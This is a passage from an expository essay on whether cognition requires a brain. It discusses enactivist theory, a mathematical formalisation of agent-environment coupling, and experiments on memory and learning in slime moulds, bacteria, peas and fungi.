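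Thompson gave up part of the enactive definition of cognition. He had described life as self-production plus cognition, but worried that this seemed to equate mind with life. He then preferred to say that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. A single cell makes sense of its world, but it isn't cognitive if that means being directed towards objects that have sides and surroundings not yet in view. This revision protects him from the charge that he has renamed swimming as thinking. It also weakens the argument that, since the whole body does the sense-making, the body is part of cognition. If only some sense-making is cognition, defenders of that argument have to show that the body is part of that kind. In a later joint statement, Thompson and Di Paolo returned to the broader definition.

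### Whales, programs and place-holders

Scientists sometimes make progress by changing what a word covers. When biologists stopped counting whales as fish, they did more than change the meaning of "fish", because the new grouping let people infer things about whales. If whales belong with cows and bats, we can expect them to have lungs, warm blood and milk, and they do.

An enactive theorist can say that "sense-maker", like "mammal", is a grouping that supports predictions. For example, sense-makers might all respond to a substance according to what they currently need, as when a cell with plenty of one food responds less to another. Watt's governor doesn't do this, but a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger only when its battery is low does, even though it doesn't produce or repair itself. So the prediction seems to depend on regulation and not on the self-production that distinguishes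 enactive theory from older theories of control. To show that sense-makers are a kind like mammals, enactive theorists need a property that self-producing systems share and well-regulated machines lack.

Their other reply is that everyone redescribes things before explaining them. Calling the activity of a brain area a "representation" of a face doesn't explain how the person recognises the face. The philosopher Shaun Gallagher calls representations "an awkward place-holder for an explanation that still needs to be given", and thinks the real explanation will be in terms of brain, body and environment. His criticism is fair for a lot of neuroscience. When "representation" only means that a brain area responds to faces, the word adds nothing to the recording.

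Computationalists have often taken the next step, however. For Newell, Shaw and Simon, an explanation of how someone solves a problem was a program that would generate the same behaviour, and they wrote such a program for proving theorems in logic. Such a program can get stuck or make mistakes that people don't, so the explanation can turn out to be wrong. The enactive counterpart is a working model such as the simulated bacteria or the agent that tells narrow hills from wide ones. These are good models of what they cover, but so far they cover much less of what people ordinarily call thinking.

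### A philosophy of nature

Meyer and Brancazio are sympathetic to the enactive approach, but in *Putting down the revolt* (2022) they argue that it won't replace the computational one, although some enactive theorists expect it to. They use Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions, in which scientists abandon a framework after persistently failing to solve the problems they set within it. They see no such crisis in computational cognitive science, where researchers keep finding and solving new problems. Enactive theorists complain that it leaves out consciousness, but many computationalists never set out to explain consciousness. Meyer and Brancazio compare the complaint to saying that a car is broken because it can't fly.

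They also deny that enactive explanations are inherently better, using the example of how people understand one another. In a common test, a child watches one doll put a toy somewhere and leave, and then a second doll moves the toy. When asked where the first doll will look, children under four usually name the new place, and older children name the old one. Psychologists who think we understand people by inferring their hidden beliefs conclude that younger children can't yet do this. Gallagher thinks we mostly perceive other people's feelings and intentions directly when we interact with them. On his view, younger children already understand people but haven't yet learned to give reasons for what someone else does, which the test requires.

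The philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds the first view, dismisses such alternatives because he thinks they have led to no new discoveries. Meyer and Brancazio think each explanation is adequate if you already share its assumptions about what cognition is, and that neither side can settle the matter without relying on its own assumptions.

They are probably right about this test, since both explanations fit the ages at which children pass, and many supporters of the inference theory accept that children learn to make these inferences partly from their culture. But rival assumptions don't always prevent a fair comparison. The experiment with altered gravity tested a model in which runners predict where the ball will land against a rule that involves no prediction, and both sides could interpret the results. For a similar comparison with children, Gallagher's side would need to say which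 children should pass earlier than the inference theory expects.

Meyer and Brancazio also reject the softer argument that anyone who looks at living things without prejudice will arrive at the enactive view. They answer that the enactive view is another lens.

Instead they support Gallagher's suggestion that the enactive approach is a *philosophy of nature*. The term comes from Peter Godfrey-Smith, who used it in 2001 to make sense of a similarly ambitious theory of biological development. A research programme guides which experiments scientists do and how they interpret them, whereas a philosophy of nature is an attempt to fit the results of several sciences into one accurate picture of the world, in its own terms if necessary. Gallagher thinks theories of the mind can go wrong in the same way as a robot whose parts were built by separate teams. Each part works, but the robot is clumsy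 because nobody thought about how the parts would work together.

If Godfrey-Smith is right that redescribing what scientists have found is part of the job of a philosophy of nature, enactive theorists can accept that they are redescribing and say that it is worth doing. But this concedes a good deal, because "cognition is not in the brain" is then a proposal about how best to describe what biologists and psychologists know, rather than a finding that neuroscientists have overlooked. Meyer and Brancazio also admit that the enactive approach doesn't yet have a comprehensive account of how the various capacities of the mind work or how to study them.

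Those who defend enactivism as a philosophy of nature don't concede that the computational picture is correct. They think a philosophy of nature can supply ideas for a new research programme if the present one stalls, and can lead to new hypotheses in the meantime. The simulated bacteria are a reasonable example of that.

### A mathematical version

If enactive concepts are too vague to have consequences, one remedy would be to define them mathematically and prove things about them. In *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, Weinstein (2025) sets out to do this for "4E" approaches, which include the embodied and enactive ones. Weinstein thinks researchers have so far used dynamical systems theory mostly as a source of metaphors for these ideas.

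In the usual mathematical model of an agent and its environment, the environment's possible states include every position of the agent's body. If you give a robot an extra joint, you have to start again with a new environment. Weinstein avoids this by describing the agent and the environment as separate systems, each with its own variables and its own rule, and stating how to join them. A state g gives every variable a value. If α is the agent's rule, β the environment's and γ the rule for the two together, the next value of a variable z is

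$$\gamma(g)(z) = \begin{cases} \alpha(g)(z) & \text{if only the agent has } z\\ \alpha(g)(z)\bullet\beta(g)(z) & \text{if they share } z\\ \beta(g)(z) & \text{if only the environment has } z \end{cases}$$

The symbol • stands for whatever operation combines the two contributions. For example, if the agent is a ball among other balls, the shared variable is the force on it, and • adds the agent's own push to the forces from outside. The same agent can now go into a different environment without any change to its rule, which is an improvement for anyone comparing bodies or environments.

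Weinstein calls a system *reducible* if it can be split into an agent's rule and an environment's rule in this way. The main theorem is that a system may be reducible at each step but not over two steps. The proof is an example with four variables, each 0 or 1: a, which only the agent has; e, which only the environment has; and p and q, which they share. At each step a and e stay the same, q takes the value of e, and p becomes 1 if a or q was 1. A single step is reducible because the agent has both a and q and can work out the new p by itself.

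After two steps, p is 1 if a or e was 1 at the start. Suppose we could split this rule too, by adding contributions and keeping only whether the total is odd or even. For fixed p and q, the agent's contribution would depend only on a and the environment's only on e. Each possible contribution would then appear twice across the four combinations of a and e, so the four results would add up to an even number. The actual results are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3, so no such split exists.

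Weinstein takes this to confirm the enactive intuition that perception over hundreds of milliseconds may not divide into an agent's part and an environment's part, even if the much faster processes underneath do. The theorem is correct, but it gives little support to anything distinctively enactive. The two-step behaviour isn't mysterious, since anyone who knows the two rules can work it out by applying them twice. The variables could just as well belong to two halves of one brain, or to a computer and a printer.

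Whether a given system is reducible also depends on the operation. If we combine contributions by taking the larger one, the two-step rule splits easily, with the agent contributing a and the environment contributing e. (Changing the example so that p becomes 1 only if a *and* q were 1 makes it impossible again.)

The second theorem is meant to give a test for reducibility when the contributions add. If changing the environment's private variables makes no difference to the next state for certain values of the agent's private variables, the test requires that the same change make no difference for any other values, and likewise with agent and environment exchanged. The theorem is false as stated, and the paper gives no proof, only a note that one will follow.

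Every reducible system passes the test, but so do some irreducible ones. Suppose the agent and the environment each have a private number, and a shared number becomes the cube of the two private numbers' sum. Changing either private number always changes the shared number, so the system always passes. But if the environment's number goes from 0 to 1, the shared number rises by 1 when the agent's number is 0 and by 7 when it is 1. If the two contributions added, the rise would be the same in both cases.

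Weinstein also defines when one set of variables causally influences another, using Judea Pearl's idea of an intervention, in which an experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value and sees what changes. But of the eight key concepts the paper lists, including autonomy, attunement and affordances (possibilities for action), it formally defines only emergence. The paper first describes emergent properties as irreducible, but under its formal definition every reducible system is emergent too.

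Weinstein imagines a four-armed octopus with a hard beak. The middle of each arm is exactly as thick as the beak. When an arm goes far enough into a hole in a wall to bend on the other side, the animal pulls its whole body through. It doesn't have to judge the size of the hole, because any hole wide enough for the middle of an arm is wide enough for the beak. Enactive theorists call such a fit between body and surroundings attunement. The new mathematics can describe the animal and the wall as separate systems and then join them, but it doesn't yet distinguish an animal attuned to holes from one that gets through by luck.

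## Behaviour without a brain and where cognition begins

The bacterium that enactive theorists use as their standard example has no neurons. If it has cognition, the claim that all cognition takes place in the brain is false, even if it is true of people. Biologists have also reported memory or learning in slime moulds, plants and fungi, which have no neurons either. Experiments can show what these organisms do and rule out some simple explanations. Whether the behaviour counts as cognition depends partly on what the word means, which researchers disagree about.

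### A trail that works as a memory

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei that can spread across several square metres. It crawls over the forest floor, leaving a mat of clear slime behind it. Its parts pulse rhythmically, and where the cell senses food, the pulsing speeds up and the cell's contents flow towards it.

In *Slime mold uses an externalized spatial "memory" to navigate in complex environments*, Reid, Latty and colleagues (2012) gave slime moulds a problem that engineers use to test mobile robots. A robot that always heads straight for its goal gets stuck inside a U-shaped wall, because it would have to move away from the goal to get out. Reid and colleagues laid a U of dry plastic film on a dish of agar jelly, between the slime mould and a well of glucose. The glucose spread through the jelly and drew the cell into the U, and the cell would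 not cross the film. Within 120 hours, 23 of 24 cells had reached the glucose. Another 24 cells faced the same task on jelly that other slime moulds had already covered in slime, so a fresh trail didn't stand out. Only eight succeeded, and as a group they spent almost ten times as long as the first group on ground they had already visited.

When Reid and colleagues removed the U, cells on coated jelly did about as well as cells on clean jelly. So the coating probably didn't hinder the cells in some other way, such as by hiding the glucose, and the cells very likely rely on their trails to get out of the U.

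The simplest explanation for why slime moulds avoid slime trails is that slime is a mild repellent. In a Y-shaped maze with slime in one arm, 39 of 40 cells took the clean arm. When both arms had slime, the cells went in anyway and showed no preference, which is why Reid and colleagues call the avoidance a choice. But slime moulds will also cross a weak dose of a bitter chemical if there is no other way to reach food. The slime in the maze also came from other samples of the laboratory stock, so the 39 cells were avoiding an arm they had never explored. A trail shows that some slime mould has been there, so it works as a cell's memory only if most of the slime the cell meets is its own.

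The experiment doesn't exclude this explanation. Even if the explanation is true, the result is interesting because it shows how little a cell needs to solve the problem. Reid and colleagues suggest that chemical trails were a first step towards the evolution of internal memory. If the trail is a memory, it is outside the organism, like Otto's notebook, although its meaning doesn't come from human convention. But a memory isn't necessarily cognitive. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on this organism, defines memory as the means of storing and retrieving information, and accepts that computers have it too.

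### Getting used to quinine

In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) looked for a change inside the cell. Habituation, one of the simplest forms of learning, is the weakening of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus, as when someone stops noticing a ticking clock.

Every day for five days, each slime mould had to cross a short bridge of jelly to reach a patch of oats. The bridge was plain for 200 of them, and contained quinine for 140 and caffeine for 70. On the first day, slime moulds with a plain bridge moved onto it after about an hour and took about another hour to cross. Those that met quinine waited two and a half hours, then took four hours to cross in a thin strand. By the sixth day, the quinine group spread out as widely as the plain group but was still somewhat slower.

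Boisseau and colleagues also gave some cells the repellent that was new to them. Cells used to quinine reacted to caffeine as strongly as untrained cells did, and the reverse was also true. After two days of bridges without repellent, the response to quinine returned in full and the response to caffeine in part. These results rule out fatigue and a general loss of sensitivity. The habituation could still be a change in the cell's sensitivity to one particular chemical, and Boisseau and colleagues think it probably happens in the sensors.

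Boussard, Delescluse and colleagues (2019), in *Memory inception and preservation in slime moulds*, found a likely mechanism for habituation to a third repellent, salt. They fed slime moulds salted oats for six days. The cells took up sodium, and the more they contained, the less they avoided salt. When the salted food stopped, the cells got rid of most of the sodium. The researchers then placed drops of salt water on untrained cells. Two hours later these cells had absorbed the drops and behaved as if habituated. Trained cells that spent a month in a dry, dormant state kept their sodium and were still habituated afterwards.

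Boussard and colleagues describe the absorbed salt as a "circulating memory". A sceptic can say that a cell already full of salt has less to react to when it meets more. The forced absorption supports the sceptic, because it produced the same behaviour without repeated encounters to learn from. This evidence isn't decisive, since two hours under a drop of salt water is also an experience of salt, and the cells might deal with quinine differently. A physical mechanism doesn't rule out memory either, because human memories also depend on physical changes. But nobody has shown that the slime mould uses the stored salt for anything except reacting less to salt.

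If a weakening response were enough for cognition, some crystals would be cognitive. *Habituation based synaptic plasticity and organismic learning in a quantum perovskite* reports habituation in samarium nickel oxide and compares it directly with habituation in the slime mould. Nishi, Tero and colleagues (2026) model the organism's habituation with equations in *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba*.

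### What a bacterium remembers

The evidence for memory in *Escherichia coli* is much stronger. *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006) uses the bacterium as its main example. Slow enzymes reset its receptors by adding and removing small chemical tags called methyl groups, and the number of tags reflects how much attractant there was a few seconds ago.

A simplified model shows how this lets the cell climb a gradient. Let L be the strength of the attractant signal, m the level of the tags, and a the activity that makes the cell tumble:

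$$a = m - L, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = k\,(a_0 - a)$$

Here a₀ is the normal level of activity and k sets how fast the tags adjust. If L stays constant, a always returns to a₀, however strong the signal is. If L rises at a steady rate r, a settles at a₀ − r/k, so the cell tumbles less for as long as it is moving towards higher concentrations. The tags then settle at

$$m(t) = a_0 + L\!\left(t - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

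If k is 0.2 per second, m records the signal from five seconds ago. The fast pathway from the receptors to the motors in effect subtracts that record from the present signal.

The bacterium uses integral feedback, a method that engineers use in cruise control. The controller adds up past errors in speed, which lets it hold the same speed on a hill as on the flat. So we can explain the bacterium's behaviour without mentioning cognition, and because that explanation is correct, no further experiment on its swimming could rule it out. The question is whether a system that works like this has cognition, and van Duijn and colleagues think a living one does.

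### Peas and a fan

Learning to connect two unrelated events would be more impressive, because evolution can't have built in a response to an arbitrary signal. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016) claimed to have shown this in peas in *Learning by Association in Plants*. They adapted Pavlov's experiment, in which dogs learned to salivate at a sound that preceded food.

Each pea seedling grew in the dark in a Y-shaped tube. In three sessions a day for three days, a small fan blew from one arm and then a blue light came on for an hour. For some seedlings the light was always in the same arm as the fan, and for others always in the opposite arm. The arms changed between sessions, so only the position of the fan indicated where the light would be. On the fourth day, when the seedlings had grown far enough to enter an arm, the 26 test seedlings got the fan without the light. The fan was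 placed so that it predicted light in the arm opposite the one where the light had last been. The other 19 seedlings got neither fan nor light.

All 19 undisturbed seedlings grew towards where the light had last been, as peas normally would. Among the test seedlings, 62 per cent of the same-arm group and 69 per cent of the opposite-arm group grew where the fan's position indicated there would be light.

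The fan may simply have stopped the seedlings from growing towards the last light, so that their direction was random. The two percentages amount to 17 of 26 seedlings, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in twelve. The difference from the undisturbed seedlings is much more striking, but disruption would produce that too. A second experiment by Gagliano and colleagues makes disruption somewhat less likely. Seedlings trained during their artificial day again mostly followed the fan, but only 20 per cent of those trained during their artificial night did. The others grew towards the last light, so disruption could explain both results only if the fan disrupted growth by day but not at night. Gagliano and colleagues conclude that peas learn at the time of day when light is normally available.

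Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, repeated the experiment with more seedlings and an independent observer who didn't know how each seedling had been treated. Markel compared 61 test seedlings with 60 undisturbed ones in the same-arm condition, and 42 with 40 in the opposite-arm condition. Neither comparison showed a significant effect of the fan. Markel also tested whether fans interfere with growth towards light in seedlings without fan training, and found no significant effect.

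Markel's undisturbed seedlings only slightly favoured the last light. In *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'*, Gagliano and colleagues object that nobody can teach a plant to expect a light that it doesn't reliably grow towards. They suspect that light leaked between Markel's closely spaced tubes. In reply, Markel concedes that there was more background light but argues that most of the light reaching each seedling came from its own tube. Markel adds that it is surprising for seedlings to grow without fail towards the last of several brief lights, since seedlings of another species have barely begun to bend after an hour.

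Markel's experiment was therefore a weak test of learning, and does not show that peas can't learn. But the claim that peas learn by association rests on one laboratory's results. *Debunking a myth* cites a review which found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results from earlier studies of association in plants, most of them from the 1960s. At present there is no good reason to believe the claim.

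### Four criteria and a fungus

Without an agreed criterion, even a secure result leaves the question of cognition open. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, proposes that a living system has minimal cognition if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses feedback to regulate its behaviour.
2. It keeps the internal conditions that it needs to survive within bounds.
3. Its past interactions with its surroundings change how it behaves now.
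4. It can change over different periods of time in ways that prepare it for the future.

Šekrst argues that fungi meet all four. In one experiment, Yu Fukasawa, Melanie Savoury and Lynne Boddy let a wood-rotting fungus grow from a block of wood to a new piece. They then moved the original block to fresh soil, where more threads grew from the side that had faced the new wood. In another experiment, researchers warmed 19 species of soil fungi to 35°C before exposing them to 40°C. Eight species grew better at 40°C than they did without the warm-up.

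The first result has an obvious non-cognitive explanation, that more living threads remained on the side where the fungus had been growing. Šekrst acknowledges this, and also that nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, but replies that a lasting physical bias towards past food is what memory is, so the explanation is compatible with memory. A bent branch also keeps a physical trace of past forces, but Šekrst doesn't count this as memory because the bend doesn't help the tree regulate itself.

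That excludes the branch but not a suntan, since sunlight darkens the skin and darker skin gives some protection the next time. This closely resembles the heat experiment, which some biologists describe as acclimation, not memory. Šekrst thinks acclimation and memory may lie on a continuum. The argument also takes the regrowth from one fungus and the best evidence of preparation for the future from the spores of others, so it is about fungi in general and doesn't show that any one of them meets all four conditions.

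### Moving and metabolising

Van Duijn and colleagues are stricter about what counts as cognition. They object to Maturana and Varela's view that cognition and life are the same, because a theory of cognition ought to distinguish what a rabbit does from what a carrot does. They quote another group's remark that "Seeing cognition everywhere is virtually equivalent to seeing it nowhere in particular."

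Van Duijn and colleagues propose that minimal cognition is sensorimotor coordination in a self-producing organism. When glucose runs out and lactose is plentiful, *E. coli* switches on the genes it needs to digest lactose. They don't count this as cognition, because the cell adapts to its surroundings only by changing its own chemistry. They do count swimming up a chemical gradient, because the cell changes its position and so improves the conditions for its chemistry. Thermostats and light-seeking robots don't qualify because they don't produce themselves.

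Barandiaran and Moreno's definition, by contrast, excludes the bacterium, which has no partly independent web of neural habits. Van Duijn and colleagues reasonably reply that if nervous systems matter because of what they do, someone must specify that function and show that nothing else can perform it. But their own criterion is hard to apply to organisms that move by growing. A pea that bends towards a lamp senses the light and changes the position of its leaves, and it isn't clear why this should count less than swimming, unless speed matters. They also say that interaction with the surroundings is part of the bacterium's cognitive process, but as with Beer's agent, this depends on how we define cognition.

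### Eight signs of flexibility

The philosopher Cameron Buckner starts from animals that psychologists already test. Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, collects eight abilities that comparative psychologists look for when they want to know whether an animal's behaviour is cognitive:

- responding to the same cue differently in different contexts
- learning quickly
- sorting things into classes with sharp boundaries
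- learning abstract relations, such as "same" and "different"
- combining information from several senses
- holding back a habit when circumstances change
- putting things in order
- forming expectations and noticing when they fail

Researchers test whether an animal can put things in order by rewarding it for choosing A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then offering it B and D together for the first time. Choosing B and choosing D have been rewarded equally often, so simple association gives the animal no reason to prefer either. An animal that picks B has apparently worked out the order.

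On Buckner's theory, a process doesn't need all eight abilities to be cognitive, but one or two are not enough. A shared mechanism should explain why the abilities tend to occur together. Similarly, metals tend to be shiny, dense and good at conducting electricity because of how their outer electrons behave, and mercury is still a metal although it is liquid at room temperature. Buckner suggests that the mechanism in mammals may involve the hippocampus and nearby areas, or a type of connection between widely spread parts of the brain. Octopuses and bees may be borderline cases.

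Comparative psychologists usually treat simple association as the alternative they must rule out before they call a behaviour cognitive. By this standard, nobody has shown cognition in slime moulds or bacteria, and a successful experiment with peas would not have shown it in peas either.

An advantage of the theory is that evidence could count against it. If the eight abilities turned out not to go together, or to have unrelated causes, cognition in this sense would not be a natural kind. Buckner says the evidence is still inconclusive. The theory's weakness is that psychologists designed many of these tests to find abilities they already valued in people and apes, and that Buckner looks for the mechanism in brains. An organism that dealt flexibly with its world in a quite different way might fail the tests because nobody had thought of one it could pass.

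### No mark of the cognitive

Philosophers have made many proposals about where cognition begins. Gough (2023) discusses two in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive*. One requires the ability to reason about non-actual situations. The other requires only that a system act so as to keep its expected future "surprise" low, which supporters of this proposal think *E. coli* does. Gough points out that neither side denies that the other's capacity exists or is worth studying, and that calling either capacity "cognition" explains nothing more about it.

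Supporters of the wide definition worry that a narrow one leads people to underrate simple organisms. Gough answers that someone can be deeply impressed by what a bacterium does and still have reasons not to call it cognitive. This seems right, and calling a bacterium cognitive doesn't make its chemistry any more sophisticated either. Gough thinks a description of cognition should help people in different fields communicate, and that a precise definition that favours one side of the dispute does this poorly.

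Facchin (2023), in *Why can't we say what cognition is*, argues that nobody can currently provide a *mark of the cognitive*, a set of conditions that all and only cognitive processes meet. Such a mark might capture the everyday idea of cognition, but Facchin doubts that there is such an idea, or that it would supply the right conditions if there were. It might instead pick out a genuine scientific kind, as "metal" does, but cognitive scientists work in many separate traditions that use the word "cognition" differently, and we have no reason to expect these traditions to converge.

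Facchin's conclusion is about the present state of the science, so a theory like Buckner's could still succeed. In the meantime, the conclusion would leave both sides of the argument about brains needing a criterion of cognition that the other has reason to accept. One side says that the slime mould has cognition and so refutes the brain-bound view, and the other says that it can't have cognition because it has no neurons. Adams and Aizawa's requirement of underived content is no more widely accepted than the other proposed criteria.

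### Cognition everywhere

The opinion piece *Cognition is not exceptional* (McGregor, 2018) goes to the opposite extreme from the brain-bound view. It discusses what McGregor calls "radical pancognitivism", the view that every physical system in the universe has cognition. He doesn't try to persuade anyone that this is true, only to get it taken seriously. He points out that humans have repeatedly claimed to belong to a special group with some unique privilege, and have eventually been proved wrong.

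The history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that every boundary is an illusion. Biologists gave up the idea that living things contain a vital force, yet they still distinguish a mouse from a stone. If everything had cognition, we would need a new word for what a person planning a journey has and a stone lacks, and we would then have to argue about where to draw the line for that word.

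Even so, the view is a useful challenge to anyone who proposes a criterion for cognition. If responding to the surroundings and keeping a lasting trace of the past are enough to make the slime mould cognitive, they seem to be enough for a thermostat whose metal strip slowly warps, and for the nickel oxide crystal. The oil droplets that Brancazio and Meyer discuss would probably qualify too. Van Duijn and colleagues and Šekrst can exclude these things on the grounds that they are not alive, but must then explain why being alive should matter to cognition. Enactive theorists answer that only a living thing has something at stake, but their opponents don't accept this.

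Stricter criteria risk being too narrow. Planning, language and reasoning about what might have been easily exclude the thermostat, but we may have chosen them only because people have them. Defenders of the brain-bound view who use such a list and find that everything on it happens in brains have learned little about whether cognition needs a brain. Buckner's approach is less open to this objection because it also requires a common mechanism.

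### From slime moulds to people

If slime moulds and bacteria have cognition, then some cognition takes place without a brain, and the brain-bound view can't be true of everything that has cognition. Human cognition could still take place in the brain, just as human digestion takes place in the gut even though an amoeba digests its food without a stomach. Adams and Aizawa's case for the brain rests on evidence about people, so cognition in brainless organisms wouldn't refute it.

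The bacterium doesn't show that cognition extends beyond the organism, because its receptors, its signalling proteins and its record of the last few seconds are all part of the cell. A defender of the brain-bound view could give up the word "brain" and say that cognition takes place in whatever internal system controls an organism's behaviour, which in people is the nervous system. The slime mould's trail is harder to fit into this revised view because it lies outside the cell. But the trail would count against the view only if it were part of a cognitive process and not just an external cue, and the same question arises about Otto's notebook.

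Van Duijn and colleagues hope to connect the two cases through evolution, because they think nervous systems work on sensorimotor principles already present in bacteria. They may be right, but a shared origin doesn't show where human cognition takes place. Some human white blood cells crawl up chemical gradients towards invading bacteria, and on a sensorimotor criterion they may well have minimal cognition. If so, a person's bloodstream would contain cognition that isn't the person's own.

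Conversely, Otto's notebook could be part of his memory even if no slime mould or bacterium had any cognition, so neither claim depends on the other.

Schlicht and Starzak (2019) point out that evidence from organisms without a nervous system means enactivists must also explain what the brain contributes in animals that have one. After Henry Molaison's brain surgery, his body continued to maintain itself, but no other part of it took over the functions of the tissue he had lost.
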